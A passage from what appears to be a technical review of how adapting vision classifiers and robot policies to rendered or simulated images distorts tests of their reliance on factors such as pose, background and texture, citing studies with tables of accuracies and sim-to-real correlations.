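Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning hurt robustness, because the average drop grew. But it grew by only 0.62 points, and the drops for background and size shrank. Accuracy at unusual values was higher after fine-tuning for all five factors. Someone choosing a model for overturned chairs would go by accuracy and choose the fine-tuned one, though its advantage for pose is only about 2.5 points.

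Much of the disagreement comes from one model, MAE, which learned without labels by reconstructing images. After probing, it had the smallest pose drop of the eleven, 13.77 points, but only because it was right on 21.11% of renders at ordinary values. At unusual poses it was right on about 7%, the worst result of all. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy at unusual poses to about 23% and its pose drop to 50.50 points, so it appeared far less robust even though it was three times as accurate at those poses. Without MAE, the average drop over the five factors falls from 21.0 points after probing to 19.4 after fine-tuning. The pose drop still grows, from 44.9 to 49.9 points, while the drop for lighting colour stays about the same and the other three shrink.

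The conclusion about fine-tuning therefore holds only for pose, and even there the average result does not apply to every model. Accuracy at unusual poses rose in eight of the eleven models and fell in three. It fell most clearly in the ResNet-50 trained on the smaller ImageNet, from 35.1% to 30.3%, while that model's accuracy at ordinary values rose from 77.4% to 81.0%. Fine-tuning made this model worse at unusual poses by either measure, possibly by distorting its features as described in the previous section.

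The gains from fine-tuning show more about pose than the drops in accuracy do. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 10.5 points at ordinary values and by 9 to 15 points when background, size, position or lighting colour varied, but by only 2.5 points at unusual poses. What the models learned from upright renders carried over to new backgrounds and sizes but hardly at all to new poses. Reliance on pose would produce this pattern, but so would an interaction between rendering and pose that adaptation did not remove.

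CLIP allows a rough comparison with no adaptation because it can classify an image by matching it to a written class name. Without adaptation, it correctly classified 30.1% of renders at ordinary values and 16.0% at unusual poses, a drop of 14 points. The drop was 42 points after probing and 51 after fine-tuning. These drops are not comparable in points, although Ibrahim and colleagues call the gaps with and without adaptation comparable. The drop was small before adaptation because accuracy had little room to fall. As a share of its accuracy at ordinary values, CLIP kept 53% at unusual poses before adaptation, 41% after probing and 38% after fine-tuning. The loss is therefore larger after adaptation on both scales, but its size depends on the scale, which the final attribution has to settle.

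Adapting CLIP by fine-tuning raised its accuracy on new backgrounds from 23.6% to 65.2%, but its accuracy at unusual poses only from 16.0% to 31.0%. Rendering may not be the only reason for the low accuracy before fine-tuning, since the written class names may also have suited the objects poorly. Rewording the prompt gave accuracies between 25% and 31% at ordinary values.

Small differences between models mean little. In the study's detailed results, nearly all the accuracies at ordinary values are multiples of 1/54, which suggests that each comes from a few dozen renders, perhaps one per class. If so, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 5 points. An error in a model's accuracy at ordinary values shifts all five of its drops equally, so it does not affect the finding that pose matters most.

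### When only part of the adaptation set varies

Ibrahim and colleagues also put unusual values into the adaptation set, and the effect depended on how they distributed those values across objects. When every object appeared at unusual values in some of its renders, the drops shrank for all five factors, although the drops for pose and size were still large when half the renders varied. When only some objects appeared at unusual values, a small amount of variation did harm. The table gives accuracy on held-out objects, averaged over the eleven fine-tuned models.

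| Objects that varied in adaptation | Accuracy at varied positions | Accuracy at varied poses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 32.7% |
| 5% | 45.3% | 35.5% |
| 25% | 67.7% | 57.5% |
| 50% | 73.7% | 63.8% |
| 75% | 77.3% | 66.9% |
| 95% | 79.7% | 68.7% |

The position drop was about 6 points when no objects varied and nearly 40 when 5% of them did. The drop for lighting colour rose from about 2 points to a similar level. Accuracy at ordinary values did not fall, so the larger drops reflect a real loss at unusual values. The models recovered their original accuracy at varied positions only when about three quarters of the objects varied. Accuracy at varied poses did not fall in this way, probably because it was so low to begin with.

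Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the harm to overfitting. If off-centre renders show only a handful of objects, a model can learn to name those objects off-centre without learning that position is irrelevant. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) similarly reports that networks trained on shifted images became more tolerant of shifts mainly in images prepared in the same way as the training images. An imbalance in the data could make the overfitting worse. If 5% of the objects were varied and each contributed all 101 of its renders, while every other object contributed one, the varied objects would supply about five sixths of the adaptation set.

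#### How adaptation can create a failure

Varying a factor for only some classes also makes it a clue to the class. Suppose the original classifier ignores the colour of the light, and the shape of a rendered sofa favours "sofa" over "chair" by 4 to 1 in white or blue light. The tester then adapts it on renders in which chairs appear in both colours but sofas only in white. The model learns to treat blue light as evidence for a chair, say by 10 to 1. The odds for a sofa in blue light are now 10 to 4 in favour of "chair", although the evidence from shape has not changed. Accuracy then drops in blue light, and the tester wrongly concludes that the original classifier relied on lighting.

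Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by varying half of the objects in each of 27 randomly chosen classes, which were half of all the classes. After fine-tuning, the classes that had varied did better than the others by 50 points on average (60.25 for pose and 45.91 for position). They compare this with the average drop of about 20 points without any variation, but the two figures measure different things, since the 50 points are a difference between groups of classes and could partly reflect improvement in the classes that varied.

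The accuracies from the earlier experiment limit that improvement. Accuracy at varied positions was 76.4% when no class varied. Even if the varied classes had reached 100%, a gap of 45.9 points would put the others at 54.1%, 22 points lower than before. For lighting colour, the same calculation gives a loss of at least 29 points. So, assuming the two halves started about equal, partial variation created new failures in the models. For pose, the calculation is inconclusive, because the classes that did not vary could have reached 39.8%, above their starting level.

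The harm to a class hardly depended on how similar it was to the classes that had varied. Ibrahim and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the class names. Only classes very similar to one that had varied did better than the rest, and the most dissimilar classes did worst.

Theory suggests why tolerance to a factor doesn't spread from one class to another. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, studied very wide networks, whose output for a new image x is approximately a weighted sum over the training images:

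f(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i)

Here k measures how similar two images are under the network's architecture, and training sets the weights α_i. The network therefore labels an overturned sofa according to the training images it most resembles. If the training set shows sofas only upright but chairs in every pose, the closest match may well be an overturned chair. No term in the sum represents the general idea that turning an object over leaves its class unchanged.

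To test this on networks of normal size, Perin and Deny rotated handwritten digits to eight angles and removed the upright images of one digit from training. The networks were accurate on new images of every other combination of digit and angle but much less accurate on the missing upright digit, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. Accuracy improved when they used more angles, since the nearest training image of the same digit was then closer. According to the theory, a network predicts the correct label when the classes look different enough and their poses are sampled densely enough.

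#### Seeing more combinations

Variation across classes can help if it is spread evenly. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, trained networks from scratch to identify both an object and the direction it was viewed from. One dataset had 15,000 realistic renders of five car models from five ranges of direction, and another had photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six directions. They held some category-viewpoint pairs out of training and varied how many of the other pairs they included, keeping the total number of images fixed. The score combined accuracy on category and on viewpoint.

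As the networks were trained on more pairs, the score rose substantially on the unseen pairs and fell somewhat on the seen ones. This held for photographs as well as renders. To check whether the added pairs helped only by including viewpoints closer to the missing ones, Madan and colleagues added the closest viewpoints first and the most distant last. The score on unseen pairs still rose.

In the toy-vehicle design, every category appeared equally often, as did every viewpoint. With half of the 36 category-viewpoint pairs in training, each viewpoint occurred with three of the six categories, and each additional pair made the viewpoint less informative about the category. In the study of eleven models, by contrast, only half the classes varied, so an unusual value always meant that the image belonged to one of the same 27 classes.

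The kind of variation matters as well as the balance of the design. *PUG* reports an experiment in which a ResNet-50 learned to name 70 rendered animals. Showing some of the animals on every background lowered accuracy on the held-out backgrounds, but showing at least ten animals in every texture improved accuracy on held-out textures.

The length of training also matters. Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, found that accuracy on unseen combinations often kept rising slowly after accuracy on seen ones had levelled off. Stopping when ordinary accuracy levels off, as the previous section recommends, could therefore leave a drop that longer training would reduce. It is unclear whether this applies to adaptation, because Sakai and colleagues used training sets that already contained varied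 examples, and the rotated digits showed no such late improvement.

These results are another reason to keep unusual values of the tested factor out of the adaptation set, since adding a few overturned chairs for variety may be worse than adding none. Nuisance settings should follow the same distribution for every class, so that the model doesn't learn to associate blue light with chairs, for example. Varying these settings should have little effect on the drop for the tested factor. When Ibrahim and colleagues let half the objects vary in one factor, the drops for the other factors changed by only 1 to 3 points on average.

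Some imbalance is unavoidable because classes differ in their ordinary poses; bottles often lie on their sides in photographs, but refrigerators almost never do. If each class appears in its own ordinary poses, adaptation may strengthen a link between "lying down" and "bottle" that the model had already learned from the original photographs. If the model mostly mistakes overturned refrigerators for bottles and other classes that appeared lying down, and did not do so before adaptation, the adaptation set probably caused part of the drop.

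### Newer models

The eleven models date from 2022 or earlier. Ollikka and colleagues tested models up to 2024, including vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Their two-label test covered objects from 51 classes, and guessing would be right half the time.

| Model or observer | Upright | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
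| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Five vision-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |

Ollikka and colleagues checked for rendering shift without adapting any model. They tested the five vision-only networks on renders within 10° of upright, where accuracy ranged from 91.1% to 100%. The networks therefore coped with the graphics at ordinary poses, at least when choosing between two labels, but this test does not measure the interaction between rendering and pose. Rendering shift is hardly a concern for the two Gemini models, which did well on the unusual renders without any adaptation. Several generations of models have followed since 2024, so the low scores in the table are weak evidence about current ones.

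In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested 18 vision-language models on photographs in which objects appeared in unexpected settings or were missing from expected ones, and found significantly worse recognition. Rendering cannot explain these errors, because the images were photographs. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested models on objects that break the usual associations. The open model LLaVA-NeXT-8B answered 19.05% of the questions about object class correctly, and one commercial model answered 42.86% correctly. Both figures are multiples of 1/21, so there may have been few questions.

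Recent work on pose mostly tests whether models can judge a rotation, rather than whether they can name a rotated object. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), twelve vision-language models detected that an object had turned in 87.8% of cases on average, but systematically misjudged the angle. A model could misjudge the angle and still recognize the object from every side. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested whether vision models could mark out the same object after a change of viewpoint. DINOv3, a recent model trained without labels, was generally the best, but it was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands at the most extreme viewpoints.

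Some of these studies trained the models further, but on the skill they were testing. *Fine-Tuning VLM for Enhancing AI's Spatial Intelligence* (2026) reports large improvements in detecting rotation angles. *RotBench* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-VL-7B to tell how far an image had been rotated. It stayed accurate on upright images throughout, but for two of the rotations, accuracy on one kept rising as accuracy on the other fell. Because the training included the rotations themselves, neither study can separate rendering shift from reliance on pose. None of these tests of newer models adapted them on renders at ordinary values before measuring recognition at unusual ones, so we still have no measure of how much of the 2024 models' failure at unusual poses came from rendering.

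## Adapting robot policies to a simulator before testing them in it

The tests of newer vision models in the previous section skipped adaptation. Roboticists have taken robot policies trained on demonstrations by real robots and adapted them to simulated images before testing them in simulation. To check the results, they can run a policy on a real robot and compare the scores.

People who test robot policies would rather not rely on real trials alone. Someone has to reset the scene before each attempt, watch the robot and judge the outcome. Robots wear out, and small changes in lighting or object placement make results hard to reproduce. A simulator starts every trial from the same conditions and runs many trials at once. But a poor score in simulation has the same two explanations as a classifier's failure on a rendered chair. The policy may be unable to do the task, in which case it would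 also fail on the real robot, or it may work badly only in the simulator. A simulator can cause a policy to fail through its images and through its dynamics, meaning the way the simulated arm and objects move, whereas a classifier is affected only by the images.

### Measuring agreement between simulation and reality

Most studies run several policies in both settings and report the Pearson correlation, r, between the simulated and real success rates. It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, identified two weaknesses of r. It penalizes a simulator that ranks the policies correctly if the relation is not linear, and it can change sharply with small amounts of noise when the policies perform about equally well in reality. They therefore added the mean maximum rank violation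 (MMRV), which counts ranking mistakes by their size. If R_i is the real success rate of policy i and there are N policies, then

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| · V_ij

where V_ij is 1 if simulation and reality order policies i and j differently, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one policy succeeds in 80% of real trials and another in 50%, but the simulator ranks them the other way round. Each policy's worst violation is 0.30, so the MMRV is 0.30. A perfect ranking gives 0.

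### PolaRiS

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of real workplaces from videos lasting two to five minutes. They reconstructed each scene as many small coloured discs, a technique called Gaussian splatting, which gives nearly photographic images from any viewpoint. A generative model made the 3D objects from photographs, and a physics simulator moved the robot and the objects. Policies trained on real data still scored unreliably in these scenes, and their scores correlated too weakly with real-world performance to rank them. Jain and colleagues suspected subtle visual differences, such as different lighting and missing shadows between objects.

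Jain and colleagues mixed real and simulated parts in the same run, using one policy on three tasks. In one test, the policy received real camera images, but the real arm moved to the joint positions that the simulated arm had reached. Performance did not drop. In the other test, the policy received simulated images while the real arm carried out its actions, and the simulator copied the arm's positions. Performance fell by about 25%. Jain and colleagues concluded that the images were the main source of error. However, in this second test the objects were simulated too, and the simulator decided whether the task had succeeded, so some of the 25% may come from simulated contact between the gripper and the objects.

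#### Co-training on unrelated scenes

The remedy was a short period of co-training on real and simulated data. People controlled the simulated robot to record about 350 demonstrations in 15 simulated scenes, none of which shared a scene or an object with the test. They used the same collection method as DROID, the large set of real demonstrations on which the policies had trained, to keep the simulated robot's behaviour close to the real data. Training then minimized the weighted loss given earlier for classifiers, but with the error measured between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. The simulated data had a weight λ of 0.1, so each batch held 90% real data and 10% simulated data. Over 1,000 steps of 128 examples each, the policy saw about 12,800 simulated examples. The learning rate was still warming up throughout, which kept the update small.

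Jain and colleagues then compared simulated and real scores in six environments at two universities, on tasks such as stacking blocks and putting food in a bowl. They ran 50 simulated and 20 real trials per policy in each environment and scored partial progress as well as success. The correlation averaged 0.9 and was at least 0.81 in every environment. The simulated scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with scores on RoboArena, a large real-world benchmark for robot policies.

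These correlations are based on very few policies. The co-training covered five, and with five points a measured correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a true value between about −0.25 and 0.99. High correlations in six environments are more convincing than a high correlation in one, although all six include the same policies.

#### What the adaptation data had to contain

Jain and colleagues also varied the adaptation data. Adding demonstrations from the test scenes made little difference, and the 15 unrelated scenes alone gave about the same correlation as a set that also included the test tasks. Demonstrations of other tasks in the test scenes worked slightly better than demonstrations of the test tasks, possibly because the policies quickly overfitted to the latter. These results are encouraging for a classifier test, where the adaptation set must leave out the unusual values, because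 they show that data without the test conditions can provide most of the benefit of adaptation, at least for ranking policies.

They also repeated the co-training and testing with less realistic images: ray-traced scenes, scenes without background textures, and scenes without any textures. After co-training, all of these gave reasonably good correlations, but Gaussian splatting gave the best. Co-training can therefore compensate for some loss of realism but not all of it.

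#### Which weights ran on the real robot

Co-training creates a new policy, so it matters whether the real scores came from the original weights or the co-trained ones. If the co-trained policies ran in both the simulator and the real world, a high correlation would show that the simulator matches reality for them. It would give little evidence about the original policies, which are the ones a developer wants to assess.

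The abstract of the version that Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published at a robotics conference says that the simulated scores correlate with the real ranking of the "non-finetuned" policies, a point the 2025 preprint leaves unclear. The average correlation in the published version is 0.83, not 0.9. The paper adds that the real and simulated scores "need not be computed with the exact same policy", provided that a fixed rule turns one into the other. A classifier tester needs this comparison because it relates an adapted model's results on simulated images to the original model's results in reality.

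Jain and colleagues also changed their description of co-training. In the preprint, they wrote that the simulated data serve "only" to align the policy's visual representations, but in the published version they wrote "primarily". Simulated data can improve a policy's real-world performance when they show the test task. In *SimFoundry*, another system that builds simulated scenes from video, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the policy π0.5 on real demonstrations and another on real and simulated demonstrations together. Adding the simulated demonstrations raised the real-world success rate from 60% to 92% at putting a marker in a drawer, and from 48% to 96% at throwing away trash. Anyone who tested the co-trained copy in simulation to judge the original would be testing a much better policy. PolaRiS uses unrelated scenes for co-training, which makes a change this large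 less likely, but the correlation cannot rule out a smaller one.

### When adaptation erases the differences

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned every policy for 10,000 steps with each of five random seeds and tracked how well PolaRiS scores correlated with real-world performance. The correlation improved considerably within a few hundred steps and was consistently strong at 1,000. Further training lowered it, which they attribute to overfitting.

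Their comparison with LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, shows that heavy adaptation can hide differences between policies. Researchers usually fine-tune a policy on LIBERO's own demonstrations before testing it there. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 50,000 steps on the benchmark's largest dataset and ran 4,500 trials per policy over its 90 tasks. Nearly all the policies scored between 90 and 95%, although some did well on the real robot and others did badly.

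More trials would not have helped. With 4,500 trials, the standard error of a 92% success rate is about 0.4 points, so the benchmark already measured the small differences between policies quite precisely. Those differences were not the ones that mattered, because after fine-tuning on a benchmark's tasks, a policy's score reflects how well it learned those tasks in that simulator, which almost any competent policy can do.

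LIBERO differs from PolaRiS in more than training length. Its scenes do not copy the real test environments, and its images are less realistic. Jain and colleagues tested LIBERO policies after 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 steps and reported the best correlation, which was still poor, so long training alone can't explain the result. The PolaRiS experiment that varied the number of steps is better evidence that over-adaptation does harm, because the scenes stayed the same.

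A classifier tester could make the same mistake with chairs. Suppose the adaptation set includes overturned chairs, and training continues until accuracy stops rising. Five classifiers might then all recognize about 95% of overturned chairs in new renders, even if one originally recognized 80% of overturned chairs in photographs and another recognized 25%. The factor drop would be close to zero for all five, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the second classifier does not rely on pose.

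### Testing policies without adapting them

The alternative is to improve the simulator until the original policy works in it. Li, Hsu and colleagues did this in SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments that copy two common robot setups. To match the dynamics, they replayed recorded commands in the simulator and tuned the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until its path resembled the real arm's. To match the images, they placed simulated objects and a simulated arm in front of a photograph of the real scene, and covered the objects with textures taken from real images. They aimed only for enough realism to rank policies correctly, not for an exact copy. The published version, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, reports strong correlations between simulated and real results over more than 1,500 paired evaluations in eight families of tasks.

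A simulator that worked for earlier policies may work less well for newer ones, as has happened with SIMPLER. Jain and colleagues point out that a pasted photograph can't follow a moving camera, and most recent policies use a camera on the robot's wrist. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five recent policies and found an average correlation of 0.402 between results in SIMPLER and on the real robot.

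Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, also trained their policies only on real data, without adapting them to the simulator. They reconstructed the scenes by Gaussian splatting, as in PolaRiS, and used videos of a person handling soft objects to estimate how the objects bend and stretch. They had scanned the scenes with a phone, whose colours differ from those of the robot's cameras, so they also corrected the rendered colours. They took five photographs with the robot's cameras, rendered the scene from the same viewpoints, and fitted a quadratic function that converts rendered colours to camera colours.

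They tested four types of policy at several stages of training, which gave a wide range of success rates to compare. The table shows the correlation between simulated and real success for the full method and for the method with one of the two details left out.

| Version of the simulator | Packing a soft toy | Threading a rope | Pushing a T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
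| No colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Less accurate physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |

Colour alone made a large difference, especially for the block. Someone testing a classifier can make the same correction by photographing a few ordinary scenes and rendering them from the same viewpoints. The correction is one of the safest forms of adaptation, since it changes every pixel by the same rule and can't teach the classifier anything about chairs. But it removes only the part of the rendering shift due to colour.

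Zhang and colleagues also used the simulator to replay the commands from real trials, so the images could not influence the robot. The simulated outcome matched the real one in 79% of trials with the toy, 87% with the rope and 91% with the block. The remaining mismatches must come from the dynamics or from small differences in starting positions.

#### Unadapted policies in 2026

More recent work suggests that adaptation becomes less necessary as simulated scenes improve. Ranawaka and colleagues tested five policies in SimFoundry without adapting them to the simulator, and found an average correlation of 0.911 between real and simulated success rates over seven tasks. When they tested the same policies in PolaRiS scenes they had built for the same tasks, again without adaptation, the average correlation was about 0.31 over the six tasks for which they could calculate it. On one of these,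 putting a cup in a bowl, the correlation was −0.396, because the policy with the lowest real success rate, 68%, had the highest rate in simulation.

This is consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding that PolaRiS needed co-training. Ranawaka and colleagues ran one co-trained policy in their PolaRiS scenes, and it scored higher than the original policy, but they left it out of the comparison because they wanted to test policies unmodified. Their result therefore shows that a good reconstruction can make co-training unnecessary, but not that SimFoundry beats PolaRiS used as intended, with co-training.

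Other studies from 2026 found similar results. *DREAM* (2026) ran the same three policies in reconstructed scenes and on the robot, and the two sets of results had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy trained without simulated data gave a correlation of 0.96 on general manipulation tasks and 0.74 across all the study's tasks. Some simulators are neural networks that generate the next video frame. Jain and colleagues found that an open model of this type often hallucinated when the robot touched an object, but in *RoboWorld* (2026) a newer one reproduced the RoboArena ranking of eight policies with a correlation of 0.989.

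A very high correlation across only a few policies is weaker evidence than it looks. If the simulated and real scores of three policies were unrelated, r would still exceed 0.9 about 14% of the time. SimFoundry compared only three policies on three of its seven tasks.

### Ranking policies and explaining failures

All these correlations concern which policy is better, whereas a factor test measures the size of one model's drop in performance. A simulator can rank policies well but be bad at measuring how well each one performs. The table gives the success rates Ranawaka and colleagues measured when a robot had to open a trash can, put a cup in it and close the lid.

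| Policy | Real robot | SimFoundry |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 48% | 4% |
| π0 | 20% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 0% | 0% |

The correlation is 0.91, but the policies almost never succeed in the simulator. A developer choosing among the three would rightly pick π0.5, but a tester would wrongly conclude that π0.5 can't use a trash can, when in reality it succeeds nearly half the time. In *DREAM*, where the correlations were nearly perfect, simulated success was still 7 to 14 points below real success for most policies.

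Correlation doesn't detect such errors because it stays the same when every simulated score shifts by the same amount or shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose three classifiers lose 40, 30 and 20 points on photographs of overturned chairs but, after adaptation, lose 10, 7.5 and 5 points on renders. The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, but adaptation has hidden three quarters of each classifier's reliance on pose. An adapted model could also learn to tell simulated images from real ones and handle them differently, in which case its behaviour in simulation may reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere.

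A factor can also affect success rates without changing how policies rank. *A Practical Recipe* replaced the banana in one simulated task with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber in turn, which changed the policies' success rates but not their order. Even when a policy succeeds both in simulation and on the real robot, it may behave differently in each. On one task in *X2Real*, the policy succeeded in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but it carried out the task differently in the two settings.

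#### Comparing the effects of each factor

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* comes closest to a factor test. The study ran its five policies on nine tabletop tasks, in simulation and on a real robot, while changing one of four things: the appearance of the scene, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, or the object to be handled. For each policy it then calculated how harmful each change was compared with the others:

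I_d = (S_max − S_d) / (S_max − S_min)

S_d is the success rate under change d, and S_max and S_min are the policy's highest and lowest success rates over the four changes. The most harmful change scores 1 and the least harmful scores 0. The table shows averages over the five policies for the real robot and two of the simulators tested, before any extra adaptation.

| Change | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena |
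|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Layout | 0.679 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| Instruction | 0.241 | 0.473 | 0.031 |
| New object | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.297 |

REALM reproduced the real order of the four changes' effects. VLA-Arena exaggerated the effect of layout and understated the effect of new objects, so a developer who relied on it would work on the wrong weakness.

The study then fine-tuned the policies on a few demonstrations in REALM and tested them again. The average difference between the simulated and real values of I_d fell from 0.110 to 0.041, and the simulated and real rankings of the policies agreed more closely. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best results. With twenty, the simulated ranking was still reasonably accurate, but the policies' simulated weaknesses matched their real ones less well than without fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the policies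 had overfitted to the simulated tasks and become less sensitive to changes such as a reworded instruction. Too much adaptation can therefore make tests of individual factors unreliable even when the ranking is still accurate.

The improvement with ten demonstrations is weaker evidence than it appears. By construction, every policy's profile contains a 0 and a 1, so a simulator that finds the right best and worst cases matches two of the four values exactly, whatever the size of the real effects. The real robot made only five attempts per policy, task and change, or about 45 per policy and change, which leaves a standard error of about 7 percentage points on a success rate near 50%. The fine-tuning demonstrations also placed the objects in varied positions, so the policies practised on one of the four changes under test. The same problem would arise if someone adapted a chair classifier on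 moderately tilted chairs and then measured its reliance on upright poses.

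## How adaptation can change the cue under test

A tester who has no photographs of overturned chairs can't check an adapted classifier the way a roboticist checks a policy on a real robot. The tester therefore needs to know in advance how adaptation can distort the result, and in which direction.

Write D₀ for the factor drop of the original classifier and D₁ for that of the adapted one. The tester measures D₁ on renders but wants D₀ on photographs. The error is

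D₁(render) − D₀(photograph) = [D₁(photograph) − D₀(photograph)] + [D₁(render) − D₁(photograph)]

The first bracket is the change in factor reliance that adaptation causes, and the second is the difference between renders and photographs that remains in the adapted model. The tester blames pose too much if the total is positive and misses a real fault if it is negative.

### Training on upright chairs only

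Adapting only on upright chairs can strengthen the features that help with them and neglect the rest, as in the earlier example of feature distortion. The factor drop is then too large.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Object Detectors from 3D Models*, measured how much performance drops when training leaves out a view. They fine-tuned an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object, and then trained a separate classifier for each class on the network's last hidden layer. For 12 classes that look different from the front and the side, they removed the front views from one or both training stages and tested on photographs that included both views. The table gives average precision, from 0 to 100.

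| Front views removed from | Average of 12 classes | Trains |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 61.2 | 57.9 |
| Classifier training | 59.1 | 53.3 |
| Classifier training and fine-tuning | 56.4 | 47.4 |

Removing photographs at random from classifier training caused a loss of only 0.3 points, so most of the 2.1-point loss in the second row came from the missing view. The loss more than doubled when the fine-tuning also lacked front views, though part of the extra loss may come from having fewer photographs. The test set mixed both views, so the loss on front views alone was probably larger. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found a larger drop for pose after fine-tuning than after a linear probe. They also showed that adaptation sets in which only some objects vary can do even more harm.

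### Unusual values in the adaptation set

The opposite error occurs when the random nuisance settings vary the factor under test. In a test of pose, for example, if the tester draws camera roll from the full circle, half of the adaptation set will show chairs more than 90° from upright. The model learns to recognize chairs at these angles, so the measured drop is too small. Random photographs behind the chairs have the same effect in a test of background.

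Peng and colleagues showed that detectors trained on renders do better on photographs when the renders show objects from more directions. They trained each detector on 2,000 renders showing objects from one, two or three main directions, with random turns of up to 15°. With ImageNet features, average precision on photographs rose from 16.7 for front views alone to 19.0 with side views added and 20.5 with a third view. With features fine-tuned on PASCAL, it rose from 25.8 to 28.3 and 30.3.

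Tolerance can also spread to properties that nobody randomized. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, trained two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, to reach a red ball seen through a camera. For some agents, the colours and textures of everything except the ball changed at random at every step. The lighting and camera position never changed in training, and the scene never contained another object. The table shows how often agents with joint sensors reached the ball.

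| Test scene | Fetch, plain training | Fetch, randomized | Jaco, plain training | Jaco, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Red cube added | 24% | 96% | 26% | 97% |
| Dim light | 33% | 98% | 59% | 44% |
| Camera moved 20 cm | 0% | 15% | 40% | 36% |

Without randomization, the agents seem to have looked mainly for something red. After randomization, they could tell the ball from the cube, although they had never trained with a cube. Randomizing surfaces therefore changed the cue they used to find the ball. Similarly, a tester who randomizes only textures could make a classifier less sensitive to clutter and so underestimate the effect of clutter. One robot also became more tolerant of dim light, but the other did not, and neither coped well with the moved camera. The camera result is mildly reassuring for tests of pose, though reaching for a ball depends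 on camera position in a way that naming a chair does not.

Dai and colleagues also concluded from saliency maps that randomized agents without joint sensors relied on fewer, more reliable visual cues. They made the maps by covering one part of the image at a time and recording how much the output changed. The maps are weaker evidence than the tests with added objects. Two Jaco agents trained without randomization both lost more than 70 points when the red cube appeared, but the maps showed strong attention to the cube in one agent and very little in the other.

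Randomization can also make a model worse on plain renders. The randomized Jaco agent without joint sensors reached the ball almost every time in randomized scenes, but only 65% of the time with the simulator's simpler default colours. The agent trained without randomization succeeded in 99.5% of trials with those colours, and the other three randomized agents in at least 98%. Dai and colleagues interpret the failure as overfitting to the random visuals. A tester who adapts a model on randomly patterned renders and tests it on plain ones risks the same low baseline, which would make the measured drop too small.

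### Random textures and reliance on shape

When the adaptation set gives every chair a random surface, texture no longer helps to identify a chair, so the model has to use something else. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* how much such training can change the cue a model uses. They made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and a standard ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

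They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the outlines and destroyed the original textures. A ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary photographs chose the shape in 81% of cases after 60 passes through the repainted ones. This was an adaptation, although much longer than a tester would need. The extra training lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%, or to 74.6% when it included ordinary photographs too.

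A switch from texture to outline makes the drop too small if texture is the factor under test, but may make it too large if pose is. Wood grain looks much the same whichever way up a chair is, while the outline changes, so a classifier that has switched from grain to outline may have more trouble with overturned chairs than the original did. This is only an inference, because Geirhos and colleagues did not test pose.

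#### Whether robustness reveals the cue

Training on the repainted photographs also made ResNet-50 more robust to noise and other distortions, which Geirhos and colleagues credited to its use of shape. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation on 20 ImageNet classes in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on different versions of the photographs, including edge maps, which show only outlines. Every network except the one trained only on ordinary photographs then had a second stage of training that included them.

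| First-stage training images | Shape answers, of 100 | Texture answers, of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Photographs in painted styles | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Edge maps in painted styles | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
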